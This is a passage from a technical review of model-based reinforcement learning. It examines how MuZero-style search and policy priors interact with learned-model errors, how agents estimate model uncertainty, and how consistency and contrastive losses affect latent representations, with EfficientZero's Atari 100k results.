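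Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes such errors more harmful. Suppose the best action is worth 0.6, which the value network estimates correctly, and the other four actions are each worth 0.2. If the estimates for those four have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, at least one will exceed 0.6 about 32% of the time, and the agent will choose a bad action. The value network is most likely to make such errors after actions that the agent rarely takes, because it was trained on few of the resulting situations.

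### How the policy prior hides errors

MuZero's normal search avoids many of these errors by not trying the actions concerned. Take a node with two actions, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The search has tried the likely action 16 times, with an average rescaled value of 0.5, and the unlikely action never, so the latter's value is still at its initial 0. With the constant $C(n)$ rounded to 1.25, the selection rule gives these scores:

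$$\text{likely: } 0.5+1.25\times0.95\times\frac{\sqrt{16}}{1+16}\approx0.78$$

$$\text{unlikely: } 0+1.25\times0.05\times\frac{\sqrt{16}}{1+0}=0.25$$

The search picks the likely action again. If that action's value stays at 0.5, the search doesn't try the unlikely one until the node has had about 100 visits. A search with 50 simulations never tries it, so it makes no difference whether the model would have predicted its outcome correctly.

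Now suppose the model always gives the unlikely action a value of 1, although that action loses. With 150 simulations, the search finds this false win after about 100 simulations and spends the remaining 50 on it, but the likely action still has more visits, so the agent plays it. With 625 simulations, the false win gets more than 500 visits and the agent plays it instead. The larger budget makes the agent play worse with the same model, which may partly explain the results of the tests with 625 simulations.

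The same mechanism can hide a good move. If the unlikely action actually wins, a search of 50 simulations misses it, so the agent doesn't play it and doesn't collect the data that would correct the model and the policy network. To reduce this risk, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the tree, but not below it. In the implementation by Hamrick and colleagues, the noise has a weight of 25%, so if it is split equally between the two actions, the unlikely action's prior rises from 0.05 to about 0.16. After 16 visits to the other action, the unlikely action then scores 0.81 against the other's 0.75, and the search tries it.

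*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model for Better Decisions* (2023) studies a shortage of training data and reports that a MuZero-type agent made better decisions in Tic-Tac-Toe when its training games included more exploration. Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough for exploration to reach most positions, so the benefit may be smaller in Go.

### Value errors on rarely chosen actions

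The worked example assumes that the model is worse at predicting the results of actions to which the policy network assigns low probability. He and colleagues tested whether this is true of trained agents. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three environments: Cart Pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft) and Atari's Breakout.

They measured the model's error separately from that of the value network. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real discounted rewards with those the model predicted:

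$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_t^{(k)}\right|$$

When the agent's own search-based policy chose the actions, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the length of the training unroll (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So MuZero's model was not value equivalent to the environment even for the policy that collected its training data.

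He et al. then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 sequences from each starting state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

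In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when they evaluated the same agent's later and better policies. These errors make it harder to use the model to improve the policy, because even deeper search may not find a better policy if the model misestimates its value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

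To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues ran tree searches with and without the policy prior, using either the learned model or the real environment. They removed the value network from these searches and estimated each leaf's value with a rollout of random actions. With the learned model and no prior, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the real environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

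With the policy prior, enough search in the learned model beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with that from searching in the real environment. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the policy network. Removing the prior usually hurt search in the learned model more than search in the real environment, which suggests that the prior also helps by keeping search away from the model's errors. Breakout was an exception to this pattern, so the failure of search there is weaker evidence that the model is bad.

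A measurement in Cart Pole supports this explanation. After 2,000 training steps, the search's simulated trajectories had smaller value errors with the prior than without it. The prior kept the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model had been trained. Some other agents estimate their model's uncertainty and account for it during search, but MuZero has only this indirect protection. The policy network can also be confident and wrong, and the prior then keeps the search on the bad action.

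### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree about how much search helps at test time. He et al. found that full MuZero did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training in all three environments, while Hamrick et al. found small gains from search in most of their tasks.

The amount of training probably explains part of the difference. Hamrick and colleagues collected Atari data with 1,024 parallel actors, while He and colleagues trained their Breakout agents with a longer run of EfficientZero's settings, which are designed for learning from little data. A policy network that has trained for long enough may already have learned most of what the search can find. He and colleagues suggest this explanation for the earlier results, and it fits the results on Hero and Cheetah. In Go, many positions are new, so a policy network can't have learned the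 right move for each one.

The measured benefit of test-time search also depends on the choice of tasks. If Hamrick and colleagues had tested only Go and Acrobot, they too would have reported a large benefit.

The learned model looks much weaker in the searches of He and colleagues because they evaluate leaves with random rollouts instead of MuZero's value network. The value network estimates the return beyond the leaf, so a search that uses it may need the model for only a step or two. The random rollouts run for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, far beyond the 10-step training unroll, and consist mostly of actions that a good agent would not choose, so they test the model where it should be least accurate. They are a good test of what the model has learned about the environment, but they understate how well it works in MuZero's own search.

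Both studies may also overstate what the model contributes at test time, because they sample moves from the policy network. In the example with priors of 0.95 and 0.05, an agent that samples plays the unlikely action one time in 20. A search of 50 simulations visits only the likely action, so the agent always plays it. If the likely action is correct, search improves the agent's play even though the model provides no useful information. A fairer comparison would always use the policy network's most probable move.

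### Search with fewer simulations

Later agents use far fewer simulations per move. Danihelka and colleagues reported in 2021 that their Gumbel MuZero played Go well with only two or four, according to He and colleagues. The original MuZero can't learn much from so few because it trains its policy to match how often the search visited each action. If the search tries two actions once each and finds values of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy target still gives both actions 50%.

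Gumbel MuZero changes the search at the root of the tree by adding random noise to the policy network's scores and keeping the $k$ highest-scoring actions, according to *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero variants. If the simulation budget is larger than $k$, the search runs in phases that give more simulations to the better candidates. The policy target then depends on the values the search finds, so the action with a value of 0.9 gets more weight even after a single visit.

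This search is designed to produce a better policy than the prior, but only if its estimates are right. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the assumptions. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds that a policy that improves according to approximate search values may not improve in the real environment. In the earlier example, with two actions and $k=2$, Gumbel search would try both actions in its first two simulations and so encounter the false win.

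*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends this kind of search to continuous control. At the root, it draws some candidate actions from the current policy and others from a flattened version of that policy, so that the search also considers unlikely actions. Deeper in the tree, it draws only from the current policy. With 8 simulations, it beat an earlier MuZero-type search that used 50, and 32 simulations helped further on hard tasks. On control tasks where the agent observes the true state, EfficientZero V2 performs similarly to TD-MPC2 but predicts 32 latent states per decision instead of 9,216.

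EfficientZero V2 also limits the effect of model errors on training. Stored experience soon becomes outdated because an older, weaker policy produced it, so the agent computes new value targets for old situations by searching with its current model and policy. Search values can be badly wrong early in training and on newly collected data, so in those cases it uses targets based on several steps of real reward. This mixture worked better than using real multi-step rewards throughout, which is further evidence that search over a learned model helps training when the model's errors are limited.

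*UniZero* tested a MuZero variant that started its search from a latent state predicted over several steps, instead of an encoding of the current observation. The variant performed poorly in Pong, which the paper attributes to accumulated prediction errors. Ordinary MuZero encodes the current observation at every move, so its search starts without these accumulated errors. An agent that followed a plan for many moves without encoding new observations would lose this protection.

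### Search and overestimated values

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It compares TD-MPC2, which searches three steps ahead, with MR.Q, which acts from a policy network and trains a similar model only to improve its latent states. It then removes the search from TD-MPC2 and adds the same search to MR.Q.

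Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 simulated control tasks but made MR.Q worse on 16 of them, even though the two agents' models were about equally accurate. Neither the error in the predicted latent states nor the error in the predicted values of whole trajectories explained which agent benefited from search.

Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. When search collects the data, the recorded actions are those the search chose, but the value network's targets use the actions that the policy network would choose next. Those actions may be rare in the data. When the value network overestimates one, the search is likely to favour trajectories that lead to it. This resembles the problem with breadth-first search, although here some of the candidate actions come from the policy network.

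Their remedy is to train ten value networks and always use the lowest of the ten estimates. The ten are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar actions, so this lowers the values of those actions most. The results on four groups of tasks were:

| Tasks | MR.Q without search | With search added | With search and the lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
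| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Gym scores are relative to those of an older agent, and the other scores are rewards divided by 1,000. The version in the last column also included a few smaller changes, but cutting its value networks from ten to two lowered its Gym score by 0.63, so the extra networks account for much of the recovery there. Search clearly helped on the humanoid tasks, but the agent without search still did slightly better on the Control Suite.

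These results may not carry over fully to MuZero, because its policy network learns to imitate the search, which should reduce the mismatch between the two. But they do show that an accurate model is not enough to make search safe. Chang and colleagues also give an example in which even perfect values are not enough. At every step, an agent must choose the one correct action out of ten, and any mistake leads to a dead end. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the correct one over 3 steps, but only about one chance in 10 million over 10 steps. So when a search without a prior fails, that does not prove the model is wrong.

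Other planners from 2026 also have trouble choosing between the futures they predict. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot chose among 16 proposed action sequences. It succeeded 50.2% of the time when it chose at random and 51.6% when it used a learned value, a difference that could easily be chance. Always choosing a sequence that worked, when there was one, would have raised success to 59.4%, so good plans were available but the value estimates rarely identified them.

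*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) kept the latent states fixed and replaced only its learned planner with a sampling-based search. Average success dropped to 69.3%. Latent states that support good decisions with one planner can therefore work less well with another.

More search can also produce a plan that scores better under the model but works worse in the environment. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied how many updates a planner for LeWM used to refine one decision and kept the rest of each episode's procedure the same. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In one case, extra updates lowered the predicted distance to the goal from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Every change in outcome came from one of the eight scenes, so the experiment shows that extra search can hurt but doesn't establish how often.

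### The model as a richer network

He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may be useful mainly because it gives the agent a more powerful network for representing policies and values. Applying the dynamics function repeatedly makes the network deeper, and this deeper network could compute good values even if its intermediate latent states predicted the game poorly.

MR.Q supports the related idea that learning to predict can improve an agent that never plans. Without search, it scored 1.46 on Gym, against 0.41 for TD-MPC2 with search, and 0.84 on the Control Suite, against 0.78. TD-MPC2 did better on the version of HumanoidBench without hands, scoring 0.58 against 0.48. The two agents differ in more than their use of search, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the model alone. MuZero's gain from One-Step to Data could also come from learning to predict, because that change includes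 moving from one-step to five-step model training.

The claim doesn't explain the gain from Data to Learn+Data. Both versions had the same networks and five-step training, but targets from a deeper search raised the Sokoban score from 0% to 88% and the Go score from 35% to 56%. In Go, searching at test time added another 32 percentage points to the win rate, so a better policy network doesn't make search unnecessary there. A richer network may explain most of the gain in Hero, where one-step targets were enough, but in Sokoban and Go, comparing moves also matters.

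That comparison doesn't require an accurate model of the whole game. With a good value network, the search can often succeed by comparing a few likely moves over a few steps, where He and colleagues found the model's errors to be small. The agent can therefore play well even if its model is very wrong about moves that the search rarely considers because the policy network gives them low probability.

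## Whether an agent can tell when its model is wrong

The policy prior happens to keep MuZero's search away from many of its model's errors. An agent could avoid these errors deliberately if it could estimate how reliable each prediction is. Several groups have built estimators for this. The best ones detect a single unfamiliar step fairly well, but they are much worse at detecting a rollout that goes wrong and then returns to familiar latent states.

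### How planning finds a model's errors

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, the main danger of planning in an imperfect model. A policy that maximises its return inside the model can find transitions that the model predicts wrongly, and get high returns from them that it wouldn't get in the real environment.

An agent can overestimate the plan it chooses even if its model's errors are small and average zero. Suppose that 100 plans each have a true value of 0.5, and that the model's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 0.89, so a more thorough search produces a larger overestimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the model also has to be accurate for behaviour that is better than its training data. It usually has few examples of such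 behaviour.

An overestimate does harm only if it changes which plan looks best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

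A model is exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies' returns, for example by swapping returns of 0.5 and 0.6. Adding 10 to every return doesn't make a model exploitable, because the order stays the same. The paper proves that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that change over time, every model reverses some pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return. So a model that gives equal returns to some policies that really differ, but not to all policies, must also reverse a pair.

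The theorem doesn't establish how much return an agent loses through a reversal or whether a planner will find one. Even ranking a return of 0.500 above one of 0.501 counts as exploitation. The paper also defines a weaker version with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid it.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) trained a policy on short rollouts for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. Across tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns. More recently, *Dream-MPC* found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a double pendulum, and attributes this to its short horizon and to replanning at every step.

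### Lack of data, real randomness and ensemble disagreement

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent has too little data (epistemic uncertainty). If a coin flip decides which of two doors opens, even a perfect model can't predict which one will. If the agent has never entered a room, its model may assign a high probability to a wrong prediction about what is inside. Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the model itself may be unreliable.

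The most common way to estimate it is with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same prediction task from different random starting weights. Each network receives the current latent state and the action, and predicts a distribution over the next latent state. Where there is plenty of data, training pushes all the networks towards the same answer. Elsewhere their answers depend on how each one happens to extrapolate, so they tend to differ. For a single coordinate, the total variance splits into two parts:

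$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within the networks}+\text{variance between their means}$$

Suppose the next value is 0 or 1, depending on the coin. Five well-trained networks each predict a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so their disagreement, which is the variance of their means, is 0. In an unfamiliar room, the five might predict means of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their disagreement would then be 0.08, even if each network predicted a variance of only 0.01.

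An agent can use this disagreement in opposite ways. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the MOPO algorithm subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the imagined reward, so the policy avoids unfamiliar regions. Plan2Explore treats disagreement as a reward, so the agent visits those regions and collects the missing data.

Disagreement is informative only if the networks extrapolate differently. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, built a variant of Dreamer for a simulated game of tag. The agent imagined several futures and kept those with the highest sum of the critic's value and a bonus for disagreement. The networks' predictions soon became almost identical, and removing the bonus made little difference. The version that branched into four actions at each step averaged −53.8, against −9.2 for the best ordinary agent (a perfect score is 0). Wong suspects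 that the critic overvalued unrealistic futures early in training and that the selection then favoured them, which would be a form of model exploitation.

### Disagreement that falls while the error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement also reflects the error that accumulates over a long rollout. They trained Dreamer-type agents from images on four tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker move. On each task, they did five runs of 1 million steps with each of two models, one with Gaussian latent states and one with discrete ones, as in DreamerV3. An ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, without affecting the agent's training.

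They then generated three kinds of rollout, each 50 steps long, from 1,000 random starting states per run:

| Rollout | Does the model receive new observations? | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior-informed | Yes, before every one-step prediction | The trained policy |
| Closed-loop prior | No | The trained policy, reacting to imagined latent states |
| Open-loop prior | No | A replay of the actions from a posterior-informed rollout |

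Dreamer trains its actor on closed-loop prior rollouts. In open-loop rollouts, the replayed actions fit the imagined situation less and less well, which produces unusual combinations of state and action.

Berger and colleagues picked the 10 latent states with the lowest disagreement in each run of these rollouts as familiar starting points, and the 10 with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They generated 10 new rollouts from each state, giving 500 samples per time step for each setting. To measure the true error, they decoded body positions from the latent states and compared them with those in the simulator after the same actions.

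When the model received new observations, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, while its predictions from unfamiliar starts were inaccurate at first and then improved. In the closed-loop prior rollouts, error grew from both kinds of start. Yet disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly dropped to the same low level. An agent that relied on its model whenever disagreement was low would therefore have relied on both groups of rollouts while their errors were growing.

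Berger and colleagues attribute the drop to rollouts being pulled towards familiar regions of latent space. The ensemble was trained on plenty of data from these regions, so its predictions agree once a rollout has returned to one. Those predictions can be correct for that region even though the real system is in a different state.

Rollouts of an ensemble that predicts physical states directly offer a comparison. From an unfamiliar start, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and its uncertainty rose, so the failure was easy to detect. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses individual rollouts and the two models ran on different versions of the cheetah task.

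Over 5,000 rollouts per task, the closed-loop prior rollouts also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, while the posterior-informed rollouts predicted rewards accurately. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because the familiar regions are often those where the agent performs well. Model exploitation could produce the same bias, since the policy learned to maximise reward in this model. The size of the gap is also weak evidence of how Dreamer performs when it acts, because the simulator replayed actions chosen for imagined situations, whereas a real agent sees a new observation before each action.

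Part of the fall in disagreement may be due to how the unfamiliar states were chosen. They had the highest values out of thousands, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The ensemble is also limited because it predicts the deterministic part of the next latent state. That part doesn't depend on the new observation, so the networks could predict it perfectly even if the model's forecasts of the real environment were wrong. An ensemble that predicted the next posterior might detect more errors.

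Berger and colleagues call for a formal account of the pull towards familiar regions. They suspect that it comes from how such latent models learn, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it.

### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Their method works with models like DreamerV3, whose latent states contain discrete variables. The network that predicts the next latent state gives each possible value of a variable a score, and normally only the relative sizes of the scores matter. Wen and colleagues convert each score into a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$ and also use the total $S=\sum_i e_i$:

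$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},\qquad p_i=(1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible values, $W$ is a constant, usually 2, and $u$ is the doubt. If a variable has three values and the evidence for them is 6, 2 and 0, then the total evidence $S$ is 8, the doubt is 0.2 and the predicted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no evidence, the doubt is 1 and all three values are equally likely. DreamerV3 mixes a fixed 1% of uniform probability into its predictions. With $W = 2$, this is equivalent to a total evidence of 198 for every transition, including those the agent has never encountered.

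The ordinary loss can't determine the total evidence, because many totals give the same prediction. Wen and colleagues add a loss that pulls the evidence towards zero, so it stays high only where experienced transitions support it. They prove that this works when each combination of state and action has its own table entry. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which share weights across all combinations, so only experiments support the method for real agents.

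Doubt measured at each step has the same weakness as disagreement if it disappears when the rollout returns to familiar states. The method therefore converts each step's doubt into a trust value and multiplies these values along the rollout. In one of the paper's examples, steps 3 and 4 each have a doubt of 0.4 and all other steps are familiar. The product falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays there for the rest of the rollout. When the product is low, the actor's training relies less on the imagined future beyond that point and more on the critic's value estimate.

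Wen and colleagues tested the method on four base agents, two with recurrent models (DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer) and two with transformers (EMERALD and OC-STORM). In one test, they opened a maze room that had been closed during training. The score is the probability that a random frame from the new room has higher doubt than a random familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance. In the other test, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided the resulting doubt by the doubt under the original actions.

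| Base agent | New room: doubt | New room: latent ensemble | Random actions, walker: doubt | Random actions, walker: latent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3.11 | 1.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.13 | 1.53 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 5.62 | 4.18 |

Doubt scored better than the 11 other measures in each test, for every agent in the maze and for all 16 combinations of agent and task in the second test. But the ratios are hard to compare between measures. A measure that always rose from 10.0 to 10.5 on random rollouts would detect every one of them, yet its ratio would be only 1.05. Scores far below 0.5 in the maze are also informative. DreamerV3's image reconstruction error scored 0.06, so reversing its sign would give 0.94, which is better than doubt's score. The frames from the new room may therefore differ from the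 others in ways unrelated to novelty.

In a further test with DreamerV3, rollouts with random actions moved well away from familiar latent states, and uncertainty rose as they did. Berger and colleagues used the trained policy, and their rollouts moved back towards familiar states. The policy may therefore cause part of this return, because it has learned to bring the body back to its usual way of moving.

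Doubt also rose in a room that had only been repainted, with every wall in its old place, so doubt can reflect unfamiliarity rather than error. In one demonstration, the repainted room was a dead end, and an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. The same rule could have delayed the agent if the route to the goal had led through that room.

The effect on returns is less clear. In Crafter, a survival game, using trust to choose among eight imagined futures reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 seeds. The gain was small even though trust changed the choice at 43% of steps. An agent trained with the whole method scored 15.6%, compared with 9.0% for its base agent. But the method also changes how the model combines predictions with observations, so this result can't be attributed to trust alone. The reported uncertainty also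 covers only differences between test episodes, not between training runs. On the walker task, the return hardly changed when Wen and colleagues varied the strength of the added loss.

### Carrying uncertainty up a search tree

A tree search has to combine uncertainty from many rollouts. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extend the search of AlphaZero and MuZero to do this. Whenever the search adds a node, it stores a variance for the predicted reward and another for the predicted value, and both represent lack of data. The backup stage then passes variances up the path along with the returns:

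$$\mathrm{Var}_k=\mathrm{Var}[\hat r_k]+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{k+1}$$

The variance at the leaf is the variance of the value estimate. With no discounting, two rewards with a variance of 0.01 each and a leaf value with a variance of 0.25 give a return with a variance of 0.27, or a standard deviation of about 0.52. This sum assumes that the errors are independent. If they may be correlated, adding the standard deviations instead gives an upper bound of 0.7 on the standard deviation of the return.

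When many simulations have tried an action, the method averages their standard deviations. Adding simulations doesn't by itself shrink this average, so the method doesn't have to assume that errors in a search tree cancel out.

The search then replaces the value $Q$ in its selection rule with $Q+\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is this averaged standard deviation. Suppose action A has a value of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and action B has a value of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With $\beta=1$, B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.55, so the agent explores B. With $\beta=-1$, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.2, so the agent chooses A, the less uncertain action. Exploration also needs a separate policy prior, because the usual one would steer the search back to the actions the agent normally takes.

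Oren and colleagues tested exploration in Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step towards it carries a small penalty. On a 40×40 grid, random play has about one chance in a trillion of reaching the reward. Ordinary MuZero never found it in 20 runs. A version that used uncertainty without passing it through the search tree found it in 57% of 21 runs, with successful runs averaging about 29,900 steps. The full method, which passes uncertainty through the tree, found it in all 23 runs, averaging about 14,300 steps. AlphaZero with the same method also learned to write a short program much sooner than ordinary AlphaZero, but it had exact dynamics, so that test provides no evidence about errors in a learned model.

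These gains depend on recognising unvisited states. The MuZero agents in this comparison used visit counts, which are impractical in most large environments. MuZero's latent states may also merge situations that look equally valuable, and Oren and colleagues have to assume that novelty can still be measured in those states. Their guarantee also doesn't hold for learned dynamics. They propose a cautious rule in which the search treats everything after the first unfamiliar transition on a path as maximally uncertain. This would preserve the warning signal that Berger and colleagues saw disappear. Oren and colleagues suggest negative values of $\beta$ for cautious planning but didn't test them, so their results show better exploration but don't show whether plans become safer.

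### Unfamiliar steps and wrong trajectories

Few of these experiments test whether a signal identifies the imagined states that are actually wrong. Wen and colleagues generated 15-step rollouts, discarded the 20% of imagined states with the worst signal values, and measured how much this lowered the average error. Later states usually have larger errors, so discarding the latest ones worked as well as using trust on three tasks. A fairer test compares only states at the same depth. The last column below gives the results of that test, averaged over ten runs on four tasks.

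| Signal | Detects one unfamiliar step? | Error removed at equal depth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one model's prediction (entropy) | Worse than chance in the new room for three of four agents | 3.6% |
| Doubt about one transition | Yes, for all four agents | 6.8% |
| Trust multiplied along the rollout | Inherits the doubt of each step | 11.0% |

Trust carries some information about the error of a whole trajectory beyond what the rollout's length provides, but the 11% reduction is modest. This comparison didn't include ensemble disagreement. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, ensemble disagreement picked out starting states with large initial errors but missed the growing error during the rollout. In the maze, it failed even to identify the new room as new for two of the four agents, perhaps because the room's familiar walls produced familiar latent states. Nobody seems to have measured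 whether the variance at the root in Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search matches the real error of the return.

All these signals except the visit counts depend on latent states, so they can't detect a difference that the encoder discards. Suppose a robot's encoder gives dry and icy floors the same latent state, and the robot has trained only on dry floors. On ice, the latent state looks familiar, the ensemble's predictions agree and the estimated uncertainty is low, but the robot slips. A better uncertainty estimate wouldn't help unless the encoder gave the two floors different latent states.

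## Training objectives that tie latent states to observations

An encoder that gives dry and icy floors the same latent state needs to be trained differently; a better uncertainty estimate is not enough. One option is to add a grounding objective, an extra loss that ties latent states to real observations.

### Reconstruction and consistency losses

A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to turn each unrolled latent state into the observation that really followed. A consistency loss instead pulls the unrolled latent state towards the encoding of that observation. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, a bachelor's thesis, writes both for MuZero's unroll of $K=5$ steps:

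$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert o_{t+k}-\mathrm{dec}(z_t^{(k)})\big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\!\Big(\eta\big(\psi(z_t^{(k)})\big),\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\psi(z_{t+k})\big]\Big)$$

Here dec is the decoder, and two small extra networks, $\psi$ and $\eta$, are the projector and the predictor head. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and sg again marks a stop-gradient. The agent adds one of these losses, multiplied by a chosen weight, to MuZero's usual loss. The search doesn't use the extra networks.

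Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero's loss gives the dynamics function too little to learn from. A reward is one number and is often zero, and the value and policy targets are noisy early in training. The latent state of their agent, EfficientZero, has 2,304 numbers, so comparing it with an encoding of the observation gives much more feedback per step.

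Two latent states can differ and still get a perfect consistency score. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) match perfectly. The projector can also drop coordinates, and the predictor head can undo a rotation, much like the extra matrix in Tian and colleagues' linear problem. The loss therefore limits drift in the projected features, but the raw distance between $z_t^{(k)}$ and $z_{t+k}$ may stay large.

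### Representational collapse and its remedies

An encoder with a constant output is a trivial solution for a consistency loss, but not for a reconstruction loss.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can reach the trivial solution. Suppose that each observation is 0.9 times the previous one, the encoder multiplies an observation by $w$, and the dynamics function multiplies a latent state by $g$. For an observation of 1, the squared difference between prediction and encoding is

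$$(gw-0.9w)^2=w^2(g-0.9)^2$$

This error is zero if $g=0.9$, which is the correct dynamics, or if $w=0$, which is collapse. Gradient descent in small steps from $w=0.3$ and $g=0.5$ ends in collapse, with $g$ stuck at about 0.64, because shrinking every latent state reduces the error faster than learning the dynamics does.

The usual first remedy is to stop the gradient through the encoding of the later observation, so that the loss moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. From the same starting point, training now reaches $g=0.9$ with $w\approx0.81$. But if $g$ starts at 1.3, $w$ still shrinks to zero, so stopping the gradient prevents some collapses but not all. EfficientZero combines the stopped gradient with a predictor head, following an image-learning method called SimSiam. MuZero's other losses also help, because a constant latent state can't predict different rewards,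 but they help less when rewards are rare.

Contrastive losses penalise collapse directly. The model has to pick the encoding of the real future observation, $y^+$, out of a set that also contains encodings of other observations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x,y^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{y}\exp(\cos(x,y)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the projected prediction, the sum runs over the whole set, and $\tau$ is a constant such as 0.1. With nine wrong candidates, a collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is $\log 10\approx2.3$. An encoder that gives the right candidate a cosine of 1 and the others 0 has a loss of about 0.0004. The weakness is that an encoder can reach a low loss using any feature that distinguishes the right candidate from the others. If the candidates come from game levels with different backgrounds, recognising the background may be enough.

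Another option is to regularise the distribution of the encodings, as LeWM does with its second loss term, SIGReg. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* describes SIGReg as projecting a batch of encodings onto many random directions and testing whether the values along each direction follow a normal distribution. Collapsed encodings fail this test because they all land on one point. Encodings that pass do vary, but the variation may not concern anything the planner needs.

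### EfficientZero's results from two hours of play

The consistency loss became important with EfficientZero in 2021. Ye and colleagues used the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of interaction in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. EfficientZero adds the consistency loss to MuZero and makes two other changes. It predicts the sum of the next few rewards instead of each reward separately, so it does not have to predict exactly when a point in Pong will be lost. It also recomputes old value targets with its current model.

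| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without recomputed value targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human testers on both mean and median score with so little data. The best earlier agent had a mean human-normalized score of 70.4%. Removing EfficientZero's consistency loss reduced performance more than removing either of its other two changes.

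Removing the consistency loss lowered scores in 21 games, made no difference in Freeway and slightly raised scores in the other four, such as from 809 to 961 in Alien. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' statement that results without the loss were much poorer in every game. Individual scores also vary a lot, so the large average effect is more reliable than the result for any single game. For the agent without the loss, the paper lists 237 points in Breakout in one comparison and 12 in another, perhaps because the second used shorter training.

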